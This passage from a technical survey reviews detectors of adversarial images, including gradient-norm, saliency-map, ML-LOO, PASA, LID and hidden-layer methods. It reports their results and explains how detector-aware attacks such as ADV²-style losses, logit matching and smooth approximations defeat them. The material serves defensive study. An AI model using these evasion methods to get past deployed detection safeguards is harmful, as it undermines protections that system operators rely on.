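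Then they tested five detector-aware attacks on a simpler detector, which set thresholds on the gradient's length and the highest cosine. The AUC stayed between 87% and 96% on MNIST, the result their abstract reports. On the two-class CIFAR data it fell to between 50% and 59%, little or no better than guessing. Some of these attacks needed only slightly larger changes than before. For BIM-b, for example, the average L2 change rose from 4.42 to 4.61, while the AUC dropped to 50%.

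*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a related method that explains a prediction by reference to trusted examples, not to pixels, so it doesn't use a saliency map. The detector makes 2,000 small, partly random changes to the trained weights, keeping them close to their original values. After each change, it records the loss on each trusted image and on the new image, using the original network's prediction as the new image's label. It discards the first 250 losses for each image and correlates the rest between the new image and the trusted ones. If the losses rise and fall together, the network probably uses similar mechanisms for those images.

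Although the detector only records losses, it gets at much the same information as a gradient. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

∇ℓ(x)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x′)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and Σ describes how widely the sampling varies the weights in each direction. Dividing by the standard deviations to get a correlation cancels the lengths of both gradients. The result is a weighted version of Dhaliwal and Shintre's cosine, so to this approximation a confident adversarial example can't hide simply by having a short gradient.

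On a CIFAR-10 network, the detector's offline version had an AUC of 98.2% for PGD, 97.2% for AutoAttack, 88.8% for Square and 88.0% for FGSM. This version processes all the test inputs together. It uses the correlations to place test and trusted images on a map, then scores each test image by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say that its advantage over the online version, which scores inputs individually, is probably due in part to anomalous inputs resembling each other and so forming clusters. An attacker who submits one altered image among thousands of clean ones would not create such a cluster. The researchers tested the online version mainly on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off) and give no results for it on adversarial examples. They did not try a detector-aware attack on either version.

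### Attacking the input again

Instead of inferring from a gradient that a boundary is near, a detector can look for the boundary. If the logits were exactly linear in the pixels, the L2 distance from an image to the boundary between its predicted class ŷ and another class j would be

(z_ŷ − z_j) / ‖∇ₓ(z_ŷ − z_j)‖₂

Dividing the gap between the top two logits by a gradient length of 10 gives 0.3 for the clean logits (5, 2, 1) and 0.01 for the attacked logits (3, 3.1, 1). Real networks are not linear, so detectors run an attack on the input and measure how much effort it takes.

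*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes three detectors that attack an input and measure how easily its prediction changes. Attack as Defense counts the iterations that BIM, JSMA or an attack using only labels needs to change the prediction, and compares the count with those for known examples. AttackDist measures the size of the change to the input. It assumes that the attacker's change was close to the smallest possible one, so a second attack needs only a very small change. A third detector repeats the Carlini-Wagner attack and counts its iterations.

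Morimoto and colleagues use a second attack to recover the original label. Once another detector has flagged an image, they push it away from its predicted class until the label changes, and take the new label as the original. They expected difficulty with black-box attacks that leave images far from the boundary, and with targeted attacks that aim for a class the network considered unlikely, because these need larger changes. A detector that looks for short distances should also work poorly in both cases. It should work poorly against confident attacks too, since the logits (1, 7, 2) give a distance of 0.5 in the example above, farther than for the clean image. Roth and colleagues likewise found that adversarial images on CIFAR-10 lay farther from the nearest boundary on average than clean ones.

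### Counting steps and adding noise

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, interpret the step count in the opposite way and flag images whose labels take too many steps to change. They argue that random noise rarely changes a natural photograph's label but a gradient-based attack changes it within a few steps, and that these two properties are hard to combine. Noise easily changes the label of an adversarial image that stops near the decision boundary. To make the image robust to noise, an attacker must move it deep into the wrong class's region, where a second attack needs more steps to change its label.

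Their detector makes three measurements and flags the image if any of them exceeds its threshold:

- the total change in the class probabilities after adding Gaussian noise
- the number of PGD steps needed to reach a chosen class
- the number of PGD steps needed to reach any other class

On ImageNet, the detector caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner images at a false positive rate of 5%, when the attacker was unaware of it and had an L∞ budget of 0.03. At a budget of 0.1, these rates fell to 89.6% for PGD and 57.0% for Carlini-Wagner.

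Yu and colleagues also designed a detector-aware attack whose loss has four terms. The first term pushes the model towards the wrong label without making it overconfident, by swapping the probabilities of the correct and target classes. The second keeps the probabilities stable under noise. The other two make the label more likely to change after a single gradient step, either towards a random class or away from the current one. The table shows the detection rates for the PGD version on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1 and an FPR of 20%. The learning rate controls the size of the attack's steps.

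| Learning rate | Noise test alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the paper predicted, the attack got worse at passing the step count as it got better at passing the noise test. The detector's lowest detection rate across PGD and Carlini-Wagner was 49.0%, compared with almost zero for feature squeezing. At an FPR of 10%, the detector's lowest rate was 26.4%. Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker, with a minimum of 37.4% at an FPR of 20%, and the paper advises against using the detector there. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet one, and clean images in a lower-dimensional dataset tend to lie farther from the boundary. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds for a clean image.

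Even the 49.0% detection rate may be too high, because it comes from the best single attack setting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image. An attacker who did this with all six settings would succeed on every image where at least one setting evaded the detector, so the detection rate would be at most 49.0% and might be much lower.

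Tramèr and colleagues defeated the detector, one of the thirteen defences they circumvented in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They class their attack under four general principles: attacking the whole defence, concentrating on the parts that matter, choosing an objective that makes the attack simpler, and using a consistent loss, meaning one where a better value always means a stronger attack.

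Yu and colleagues' loss doesn't meet that last condition. The detector accepts an image only if all three measurements are below their thresholds, but the attack minimises their sum. It can therefore lower its loss by improving a measurement that already passes while another still fails. The loss also rewards a label change after one step, although the detector allows as many steps as the threshold permits. The conflict they observed between the terms therefore came partly from their attack. Natural images pass both kinds of test, so the tests are compatible in principle, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker could find an image that passes them within the budget.

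### Attacking a score that contains a gradient

An attacker who wants to lower a detector's score would normally follow the score's gradient. If the score is the length of a gradient, doing so requires second derivatives, which take more computation and may be useless. In a ReLU network, each logit is a linear function of the pixels as long as no unit switches on or off. The logit's gradient is then constant, so the derivative of its length is zero at almost every image. A loss such as cross-entropy has useful second derivatives because softmax is curved, but they still don't capture the jumps in the gradient when units switch. If the score is a step count, its derivative is also zero almost everywhere because the count is a whole number.

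This makes one way of searching for adversarial examples less effective, but the examples that would pass still exist. The attacker can replace the troublesome calculation with a smooth approximation, as Yu and colleagues did for the gradient steps in their own attack. Gradient-norm detectors can often be evaded more simply, because the attacker can control the first factor in the last-layer derivation through the logits, using only first derivatives. For example, the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ set to 3 might turn the cat image's logits into (2, 5, 1), which gives a first factor of 0.081, the same as the clean image's. Blurring doesn't prevent this, because a blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours and the attacker can aim for the same logits on the blurred copy.

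Detector-aware attacks have succeeded against scores of this kind, including the input-gradient detector and, on the two-class CIFAR data, Dhaliwal and Shintre's detector. The *GraN* experiments include no such attack. Matching the logits would control only part of what GraN measures, because activations and weights in the earlier layers also affect its norms. How much protection those layers add is untested.

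## Detecting from saliency maps and other attributions

The length of a gradient reduces the network's response to a single number, whereas a saliency map has a value for every pixel. A detector can therefore also use which parts of the image mattered and how evenly the importance is spread. If an attack makes a classifier label a cat "dog", the pixels that led to that label may differ from those that usually do.

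### How the maps are made

The simplest attribution is the input gradient of a class's score S_c, which Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps use:

φᵢ = ∂S_c / ∂xᵢ

A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, so a pixel can be essential to the prediction and still get a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records where in the image a certain pattern appears. If fᵏ is the k-th feature map, with N positions, and y_c is the logit of class c, then

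aₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂y_c / ∂fᵏᵢⱼ  and  map = ReLU( Σₖ aₖ fᵏ )

The weight aₖ is the average effect of feature map k on the logit. The result highlights regions that support class c, but only coarsely, because the feature maps are much smaller than the image.

Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline u, such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

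φᵢ = (xᵢ − uᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF( u + α(x − u) ) dα

Here F is the class's score and ∂ᵢF is its derivative with respect to pixel i. The map's values add up to F(x) − F(u), a property called completeness. If the logit for "cat" is 5 for the photograph and 1 for the black image, the values add up to 4.

Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It masks one pixel at a time, usually by setting it to zero, and records how far the probability of the predicted class c falls:

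φᵢ = f_c(x) − f_c(x with pixel i masked)

Masking each value separately is slow because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and each needs its own forward pass. Other attribution methods include relevance propagation, which the graph-based detector CIGA uses to choose its nodes.

Suppose an image has four pixels, and masking them one at a time changes the predicted class's logit by −1, −0.5, 0 and +0.5 without affecting the other logits. The table applies these changes to the clean cat image and the two attacked versions from the earlier sections. The last column is the interquartile range (IQR), the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With four values, it is the third-lowest score minus the lowest.

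| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probability of predicted class | Leave-one-out scores | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (5, 2, 1) | 0.936 | 0.092, 0.037, 0, −0.024 | 0.061 |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | (3, 3.1, 1) | 0.493 | 0.230, 0.122, 0, −0.123 | 0.245 |
| Attack that continues | (1, 7, 2) | 0.991 | 0.015, 0.006, 0, −0.004 | 0.009 |

The pixels have the same effects on the logit in all three images. Yet compared with the clean image, the scores are four times as spread out for the first attack and less than a sixth as spread out for the second. An attribution computed from the output probability therefore depends heavily on confidence, which the attacker controls.

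### Learning what maps look like

One way to use a saliency map is to give it to a second network along with the image. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, attacked a classifier, computed the input gradient for every clean and attacked image, and stacked this map onto the image as extra channels. They then trained a separate detector for each attack to distinguish clean pairs from attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught 91% to 98% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 2% to 9% of clean ones. On ten ImageNet classes, they caught 84% to 94% and wrongly flagged 7% to 11%. The paper lists only three input channels for the CIFAR-10 detector, too few for a colour image and its map. This may be a misprint, since the ImageNet detector has six.

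Detectors trained on small perturbations also worked on larger ones, but the reverse was not true. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, a detector trained at the smallest of four perturbation budgets was at least 89% accurate at all four. A detector trained at the largest was only 58% accurate at the smallest.

Zhang and colleagues first trained a detector on only the network's first-layer feature maps. It caught 99% of attacked images, but an attack aimed at both that network and the detector evaded it nearly every time, so they added the map. They say existing attacks of this kind can't be applied directly to a detector that also takes a gradient map as input. That is true of the standard procedure, but attackers can use the smooth approximations described in the previous section, and the paper doesn't report trying them.

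*Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (Ko and Lim, 2021) describes a detector trained only on clean images. Ko and Lim compute the input gradient for each training image as a saliency map and group the maps by predicted class. For each class they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map to 64 numbers and tries to rebuild it. The detector runs a new image's map through the autoencoder for its predicted class and flags the image if the rebuilt map differs too much from the original. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the average AUC was 95.8% for FGSM and 99.4% for both PGD and the momentum iterative method.

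All of these results are for MNIST, where the digits are centred on a black background and clean maps within a class probably look alike. Photographs of dogs vary much more, so a small autoencoder might rebuild many clean maps badly too. The attackers in the experiment also knew the classifier but not the detector.

### Using the map to change the image

A detector can also use the map to decide which parts of the image to change, and check whether the prediction changes. In *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) use Grad-CAM to make a second version of the image based on the region that activated the classifier, and add noise to break up the adversarial pattern. The detector flags the input if the classifier's outputs for the two versions disagree. The method is close to feature squeezing, except that a saliency map guides the simplification.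 They report detection rates generally above 80% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, about the same as feature squeezing, with better accuracy on clean images.

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, remove the important pixels:

1. Compute Integrated Gradients for the predicted class, keep the pixels with positive values, and rank them.
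2. Replace a small fraction of the highest-ranked pixels with the baseline, which makes them black, and run the classifier again.
3. If the label is unchanged, mask a larger fraction and repeat.
4. Record the fraction at which the label changes. A low fraction is suspicious.

Jha and colleagues tested this on MNIST and ImageNet with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. Masking tended to change the labels of attacked images but not those of clean ones. They conclude that the wrong answer depends on a small number of pixels with high attributions.

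Another possible explanation is that almost any change to an attacked image near a decision boundary alters its label. The results support the conclusion about a few important pixels only if masking the same number of random pixels leaves the label unchanged. The method also relies on a theorem that assumes the classifier's output falls steadily as more pixels with positive scores are masked. A neural network's output may not do this, because the effect of masking one pixel can depend on which others are already masked.

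### Adversarial patches

The idea that a few pixels decide the output makes more sense for an adversarial patch, where the attacker changes only a small region but can change it as much as they like, for example with a printed sticker. A saliency detector can look for that region, because the pixels behind the wrong answer should be inside it.

Jha and colleagues put banana, toaster and baseball patches on 1,000 ImageNet images. The banana and toaster patches had a size of 25%, and the baseball patch was 50 × 50 pixels. High attributions were more concentrated in these images than in those from ordinary attacks. In one photograph of a sailing boat, pixels showing the people on board were in the top 2% by attribution before the attack but not after it. Jha and colleagues suggest that attackers face a trade-off, since a patch that works in the physical world is harder to hide from attribution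 methods.

Many patch detectors look for regions whose saliency exceeds a fixed threshold, so an attacker who knows the threshold can try to keep a patch's saliency below it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses many thresholds instead. It measures saliency by the activations of the first convolutional layer, so it needs no gradient. For each threshold, the detector marks the positions above it, groups them into clusters, and passes the clusters' properties to a trained classifier. The amount of computation does not depend on how many patches the attacker uses.

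Byrd Victorica and colleagues argue that the range of thresholds makes the detector robust to an attacker who knows it. Using a range removes one easy target, but the attacker could still target the final classifier. A convincing detector-aware test would have to attack that classifier, using a smooth approximation in place of the thresholds.

### ML-LOO and the spread of the scores

For ordinary attacks, which change the whole image slightly, the concentration described by Jha and colleagues is less clear. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that leave-one-out scores on CIFAR-10 were more spread out for attacked images than for clean ones, as measured by the interquartile range (IQR). The two findings are compatible, because the IQR ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so a few very important pixels need not affect it. But *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues,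 2024), which used Integrated Gradients on ImageNet as Jha and colleagues did, also describes positive attributions as covering more pixels in attacked images. How well a detector based on either pattern works may therefore depend on the attack and the measurement method.

Yang and colleagues first flagged images whose leave-one-out scores had a high IQR. They tried two other measures of spread, the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation, but the IQR did slightly better. The four-pixel example shows the weakness of this detector, and they acknowledge that it works poorly when the attacker varies the confidence of the wrong answer.

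Their full method therefore also uses neurons inside the network. They reasoned that an attacked image starts out close to the original and moves away from it gradually through the layers, so the middle layers may still contain signs of uncertainty when the output is confident. The steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the outputs and the activations of chosen hidden neurons.
2. Mask each input value in turn, run the classifier again, and record how much each output and neuron changes.
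3. For each output and neuron, compute the IQR of these changes.
4. Pass the list of IQRs to a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images.

Including hidden neurons requires no extra forward passes, because the classifier already computes their activations. ML-LOO is still a layer-local detector, because its logistic regression only adds up evidence from separate neurons.

To test it, Yang and colleagues made 2,000 adversarial examples with each attack. They trained the detectors on half and tested them on the other half. The table gives the results for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with the AUC followed by the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's hidden activations are from those typical of each class. The Boundary attack uses only the labels the classifier returns.

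| Attack | ML-LOO | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% / 82% | 97.2% / 29% | 77.0% / 4% |
| PGD | 99.9% / 96% | 97.0% / 52% | 95.8% / 41% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.5% / 86% | 99.0% / 55% | 96.2% / 57% |
| DeepFool | 99.4% / 89% | 99.0% / 57% | 98.1% / 60% |
| Boundary | 99.7% / 92% | 99.0% / 64% | 96.7% / 60% |
| JSMA | 98.1% / 46% | 98.6% / 49% | 94.1% / 45% |

ML-LOO's AUCs are all high, but its TPRs differ much more. The contrast is larger on other networks. With a 121-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, ML-LOO had an AUC of 95.8% for the Carlini-Wagner attack but caught only 7% of the attacked images at an FPR of 1%.

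### What happened when the attacks changed

Yang and colleagues then trained the detectors on attacks with mixed levels of confidence. They chose the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter at random between 1 and 29 for each image, and varied the PGD perturbation budget between 1/255 and 8/255. They tested the detectors on new images from the mixed attacks and on separate low- and high-confidence versions of the attacks.

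| Test images | ML-LOO's AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 71.1% | 12% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed | 84.0% | 25% |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 98.8% | 87% |
| PGD, low confidence | 76.7% | 9% |
| PGD, mixed | 95.3% | 60% |
| PGD, high confidence | 99.6% | 89% |

ML-LOO had the highest AUC in every row. On the mixed Carlini-Wagner images, no other detector had an AUC above 65%. ML-LOO's TPR on those images was still only 25%, so using the hidden layers helps but doesn't solve the problem.

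The low-confidence rows are more surprising, because these images are near the boundary and should be easier to detect. ML-LOO's AUC for Carlini-Wagner fell from 99.5% in the first experiment to 71.1% here. The attacked images were probably the same, since a competing detector got identical results on them in both experiments, but the training data changed. When all the training attacks stop near the boundary, the logistic regression can learn to flag images near the boundary. That rule is no longer enough once the training set also contains confident attacks.

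The results for unfamiliar attacks fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO only on Carlini-Wagner images and tested it on the other five attacks. The AUC stayed above 98% for DeepFool, Boundary and JSMA, which all look for small changes. It fell to 87.9% for PGD and 79.6% for FGSM, with TPRs of 21% and 4% at an FPR of 1%. ML-LOO transferred well only to attacks that make similar kinds of changes, although Yang and colleagues interpret the experiment as evidence that the detectors transfer to unknown attacks. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

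### PASA

Bhusal and colleagues look at how a map changes when they add noise to the image, and combine this with the change in the logits. They call the method PASA, for prediction and attribution sensitivity analysis. It works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image x to get a noisy copy x′. The standard deviation is a chosen fraction of the image's range of pixel values.
2. Compute the prediction sensitivity, δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁, which is the total change in the logits.
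3. Compute the attribution sensitivity, δ₂ = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁, using Integrated Gradients for both images.
4. Compare each number with a threshold set on clean images for an FPR of 1%, 5% or 10%.
5. Flag the image if either number is on the wrong side of its threshold.

One passage of the paper instead accepts an image if either number passes, which would give a different detector with a lower FPR.

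How attacked images respond to noise depends on the dataset. Noise changes them more than clean images on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so on those three datasets PASA looks for images that are unusually stable under noise. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this stability to strong L∞ attacks pushing images far from any decision boundary.

PASA is described as unsupervised because its thresholds come from clean images. However, its noise level was chosen by testing several values on a set that included attacked images. The best level was 0.005 on MNIST, 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on ImageNet, so a developer with no examples of attacks would need another way to choose it.

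Bhusal and colleagues argue that δ₂ is proportional to the change in the logit for a network with a single layer, but this can't be right in general, because changes at different pixels can cancel in the logit but not in δ₂. Suppose the logit is the sum of four pixel values and the noise is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The logit doesn't change, but the attributions change by 0.4 in total. δ₂ can therefore give PASA information that the change in the logit doesn't. In their tests with a residual network on CIFAR-10, attribution sensitivity alone did nearly as well as the full detector. On ImageNet, the two measurements together did much better than either alone.

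### How well PASA worked

The main experiments used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images per run, with ten runs. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and BIM, each with budgets of 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, plus Carlini-Wagner and a version of PGD with an adaptive step size. The table gives the average AUC over all 14 settings. MagNet flags an image if a network trained on clean data reconstructs it badly. "IG spread" is a simplified version of Yang and colleagues' detector that uses the interquartile range of Integrated Gradients. "Noise test" is the first of the three measurements in Yu and colleagues' detector.

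| Dataset and network | PASA | MagNet | Feature squeezing | IG spread | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 94% | 84% | 90% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 80% | 79% | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93% | 79% | 40% | 61% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 77% | 60% | 65% | 38% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 87% | 34% | 38% | 45% | 48% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 79% | 35% | 39% | 47% | 45% |

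PASA has the best average on every dataset except MNIST, but the averages include budgets up to 64/255, a quarter of the pixel range, and PASA usually does better as the budget grows. With the CIFAR-10 residual network and the usual budget of 8/255, its AUC was 87% for FGSM, 83% for PGD and 75% for BIM. At an FPR of 1%, it detected 23%, 13% and 3% of these images. On ImageNet, it detected about 99% of PGD images at the same budget and FPR. Against PGD limited in L2, which made much smaller changes, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 59%.

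Some of the competing detectors also did badly because they flagged changes in the wrong direction. The noise test flags images that change too much, and its AUC for PGD at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 residual network was 14%. Flagging images that change too little would have given 86%, slightly better than PASA's 83%. But the same reversal would have lowered the noise test's AUC for Carlini-Wagner from 82% to 18%. PASA got 98% on those images, so its advantage doesn't come only from choosing the right direction.

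Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA on records of network traffic, where the classifier separates attacks from ordinary activity. PASA's AUC was between 97% and 99%, compared with 63% to 76% for IG spread. They caution that the adversarial examples were altered lists of traffic features, which may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

### Changing the label but keeping the map

All of these detectors assume that an attack on the label will also disturb the map. But the two can be controlled separately. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, changed images so that their maps were very different but their labels stayed the same. An attacker trying to avoid detection wants the reverse, a wrong label with an ordinary map. The ADV² attack, from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), looks for such images by adding a second term to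 the attack's loss:

L(F(x′), t) + c · ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖²

The first term pushes the attacked image x′ towards the wrong label t. The second keeps the map of x′ close to that of the original image x, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

Detectors based on interpretability have failed against informed attackers before. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), Tao, Ma and colleagues looked for neurons in a face-recognition network that respond to recognisable features such as eyes and noses. They built a second version of the network that relies more on those neurons, and flagged a face if the two versions disagreed about who it was. Carlini reported in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) that an attacker who knew about this detector could evade it.

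Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against attackers who knew about it, on the CIFAR-10 residual network, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255). One attack used a loss like ADV²'s to match the original image's Integrated Gradients map, another matched its logits, and a third did both. All three fooled the classifier every time.

| Attack | PASA's AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 98% | 0.065 |
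| Matching the map | 75% | 26.21 |
| Matching the logits | 76% | 0.32 |
| Matching both | 69% | 28.33 |

They conclude that PASA remains competitive and that the extra computing time makes attacks harder. But half a minute per image would do little to stop a determined attacker, and an attack that matches only the logits does nearly as much damage in a third of a second.

The attacks also optimize the wrong objective. PASA has no access to the original image, so the attacker doesn't need to reproduce that image's map or logits. Matching the logits even works against the attack, because the original logits favour the correct label. Bhusal and colleagues say they followed Tramèr and colleagues' logit-matching attack, but that attack avoided this conflict by copying the logits of a clean image from a different class. An attack designed for PASA would optimize for a misclassified image whose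 δ₁ and δ₂, averaged over noise, are on the accepted side of their thresholds. None of the three attacks includes δ₁ or δ₂ in its loss, so 69% is an upper limit on PASA's AUC against the best possible attack.

### Whether Integrated Gradients is harder to fool

Bhusal and colleagues also argue that Integrated Gradients is harder to manipulate than the plain input gradient. They compare attacks by intersection over union, which is the area highlighted in both the attacked and original maps divided by the area highlighted in either. Their attack on Integrated Gradients reached an average of 43%, while they cite 50% for ADV² against plain gradients.

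The two figures come from different papers and different attacks, so a gap of seven points could easily come from the networks, images, perturbation budgets or amount of optimisation. A low overlap also doesn't show that a detector would catch the image. To evade a detector, the attacked map has to look like a clean map of the wrong class, and two clean photographs can have maps that barely overlap.

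There is a theoretical argument for Integrated Gradients, based on completeness. The values in a map sum to F(x) − F(u), so if an attack changes the logit of a given class, that class's map must change by at least as much:

Σᵢ |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)| ≥ |F(x′) − F(x)|

For attribution methods with completeness, if the logit for "cat" falls from 5 to 1, the values in the "cat" map must change by at least 4 in total. The input gradient has no such constraint. Bhusal and colleagues cite work that found this kind of difference hard to remove for methods with completeness.

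However, the constraint applies only if both maps are computed for the same class. A detector normally computes the map for the predicted class, which the attack changes from "cat" to "dog". If the attacked logits are (2, 5, 1) and the black image has the same logit for both classes, the new "dog" map has the same sum as the old "cat" map. Even if the sum must change by 4, the change averages only about 0.0013 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. To test whether Integrated Gradients helps, researchers would need to build the same detector with each kind of map, attack both versions on the same network with the same budget, and compare how many attacked images each one detects.

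## Detecting from hidden layers, singly and as a graph

ML-LOO masks parts of the image to measure how hidden neurons respond, but a detector can also use their activations directly. Even a small network can produce thousands of activations per image, so a detector has to summarise them. Some detectors reduce each layer to one score, while others relate the layers to each other or turn the network's activity into a graph.

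### One score per layer

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, describes how an image's activations at one layer are spaced relative to those of other images. Ma, Li and colleagues proposed in 2018 that it could tell adversarial images from clean ones. To compute it, take a batch of clean images and find the k images whose activations at that layer are closest to the new image's. If r₁ is the distance to the nearest of these neighbours and r_k the distance to the farthest, then

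LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )

LID is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away. For four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is about 1.7. For neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.5. Nearly equal distances are typical of high-dimensional data, hence the name, but they also occur when an image lies outside the region that clean images occupy. Only the ratios between distances matter, so multiplying every distance by 10 leaves LID unchanged.

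Ma, Li and colleagues found that LID was higher for images from the attacks they tried than for clean images. Their detector computes LID at every layer and passes the values to a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images.

The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead measures how far the activations are from the average for each class. Let h be the activations at one layer, μ_c their average over clean images of class c, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and which units vary together. The score is

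M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose a layer has two units, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them, so they usually rise and fall together. An image scores about 1.05 if both units are 1 above the class average, but 20 if one is 1 above and the other is 1 below, even though the Euclidean distance from the average is the same in both cases. The detector can therefore detect unusual combinations of unit values within a layer. As with LID, a logistic regression then combines the scores from different layers.

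### How LID was defeated

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that an attacker could get past LID without knowing about it. The attack generated high-confidence adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 classifier. With an L∞ budget of 0.015, about half the usual 8/255, it cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. LID accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of clean ones.

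The summary table in the same paper lists an accuracy of 5% at a budget of 0.031, which is still a bad failure for LID. The higher figure might include detected examples, since 2% classified correctly plus about 3% flagged makes 5%, but that wouldn't explain the different budget.

Ma, Li and colleagues had tried a detector-aware attack that added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner loss, and it never succeeded. But the attack put no limit on the size of the change, so it could have replaced the picture with a clean photograph of something else. Its 0% success rate therefore shows that the search got stuck. *Obfuscated Gradients* traces this failure to the nearest neighbours. The gradient shows how to move relative to the current neighbours, but the best adversarial image may have different ones.

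The successful attack avoided this search. It may have worked because a confident attack moves the activations well into the region of the wrong class, where the neighbours are spaced normally. *Obfuscated Gradients* also questions whether high LID is a property of adversarial examples in general or a by-product of particular attacks. The later ML-LOO experiments suggest it is a by-product, since LID detected ordinary Carlini-Wagner images very well but did poorly once the attack's confidence varied.

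### Why separate scores can miss an abnormal pair

A detector that scores layers separately has another weakness, which would remain even if each score were perfect. Suppose unit A is in one layer and unit B is in a later one, and each is either on (1) or off (0). In clean images the two units always agree, and in attacked images they always disagree:

| A | B | Share of clean images | Share of attacked images |
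|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 50% | 0% |
| Off | Off | 50% | 0% |
| On | Off | 0% | 50% |
| Off | On | 0% | 50% |

Each unit is on in half the clean images and half the attacked ones, so neither unit alone can separate the two groups. A Mahalanobis score for either layer measures the distance from an average of 0.5, and that distance is the same whether the unit is on or off. All four patterns therefore get the same pair of scores, and no classifier given only those scores can distinguish them.

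Passing on the raw values instead of the distances doesn't help if the detector then adds up a separate contribution from each layer, as a logistic regression does. Whatever the contributions are, the two clean totals have the same sum as the two attacked totals, so if both attacked totals are above a threshold, at least one clean total is too. A detector that compares A and B directly can flag every image in which they differ and make no mistakes.

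The classifier does the same arithmetic on clean and attacked images, so an attack can't break the connection between A and B. If B responds differently to A, other units that feed into B must have changed too. A detector that read every activation in A's layer could, in principle, calculate B's activation. Comparing the layers directly means the detector doesn't have to learn that calculation.

### Learning from several layers at once

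Dense-Layer-Analysis, proposed in *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019), joins the activations from all of a classifier's dense (fully connected) layers into one long list. A second network with six dense layers, the alarm model, learns to tell whether a list came from a clean or an attacked image. Because the alarm model receives the activations themselves, not one score per layer, it can learn rules such as "A and B differ". It is therefore a cross-layer detector in the sense used here, at least when the classifier has more than one dense layer. A standard residual network has only one, which produces the logits, so there the method is essentially a classifier on the output.

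Sperl and colleagues argue that adversarial examples produce a characteristic activation pattern whatever the attack. But they recommend training a separate alarm model for each attack, because different attacks affect the activations differently. The operator decides whether one alarm is enough to reject an image or several models must agree. Rejecting an image on any single alarm catches more attacks but raises the false-positive rate. If five models each flagged a different 1% of clean images, the combined rate would be 5%.

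The method was tested on text and audio as well as images. In a plot of a small MNIST classifier's activations, images from the Carlini-Wagner attack overlapped with clean ones more than images from the other attacks did. A detector trained on attacks that are easier to detect may therefore miss subtler ones.

NIC, which Ma, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring layers and needs only clean images for training. It cuts the classifier off after each layer and adds a small output layer that converts the many activations there into a short list of class probabilities. NIC then learns which pairs of lists normally occur at consecutive layers, using a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples.

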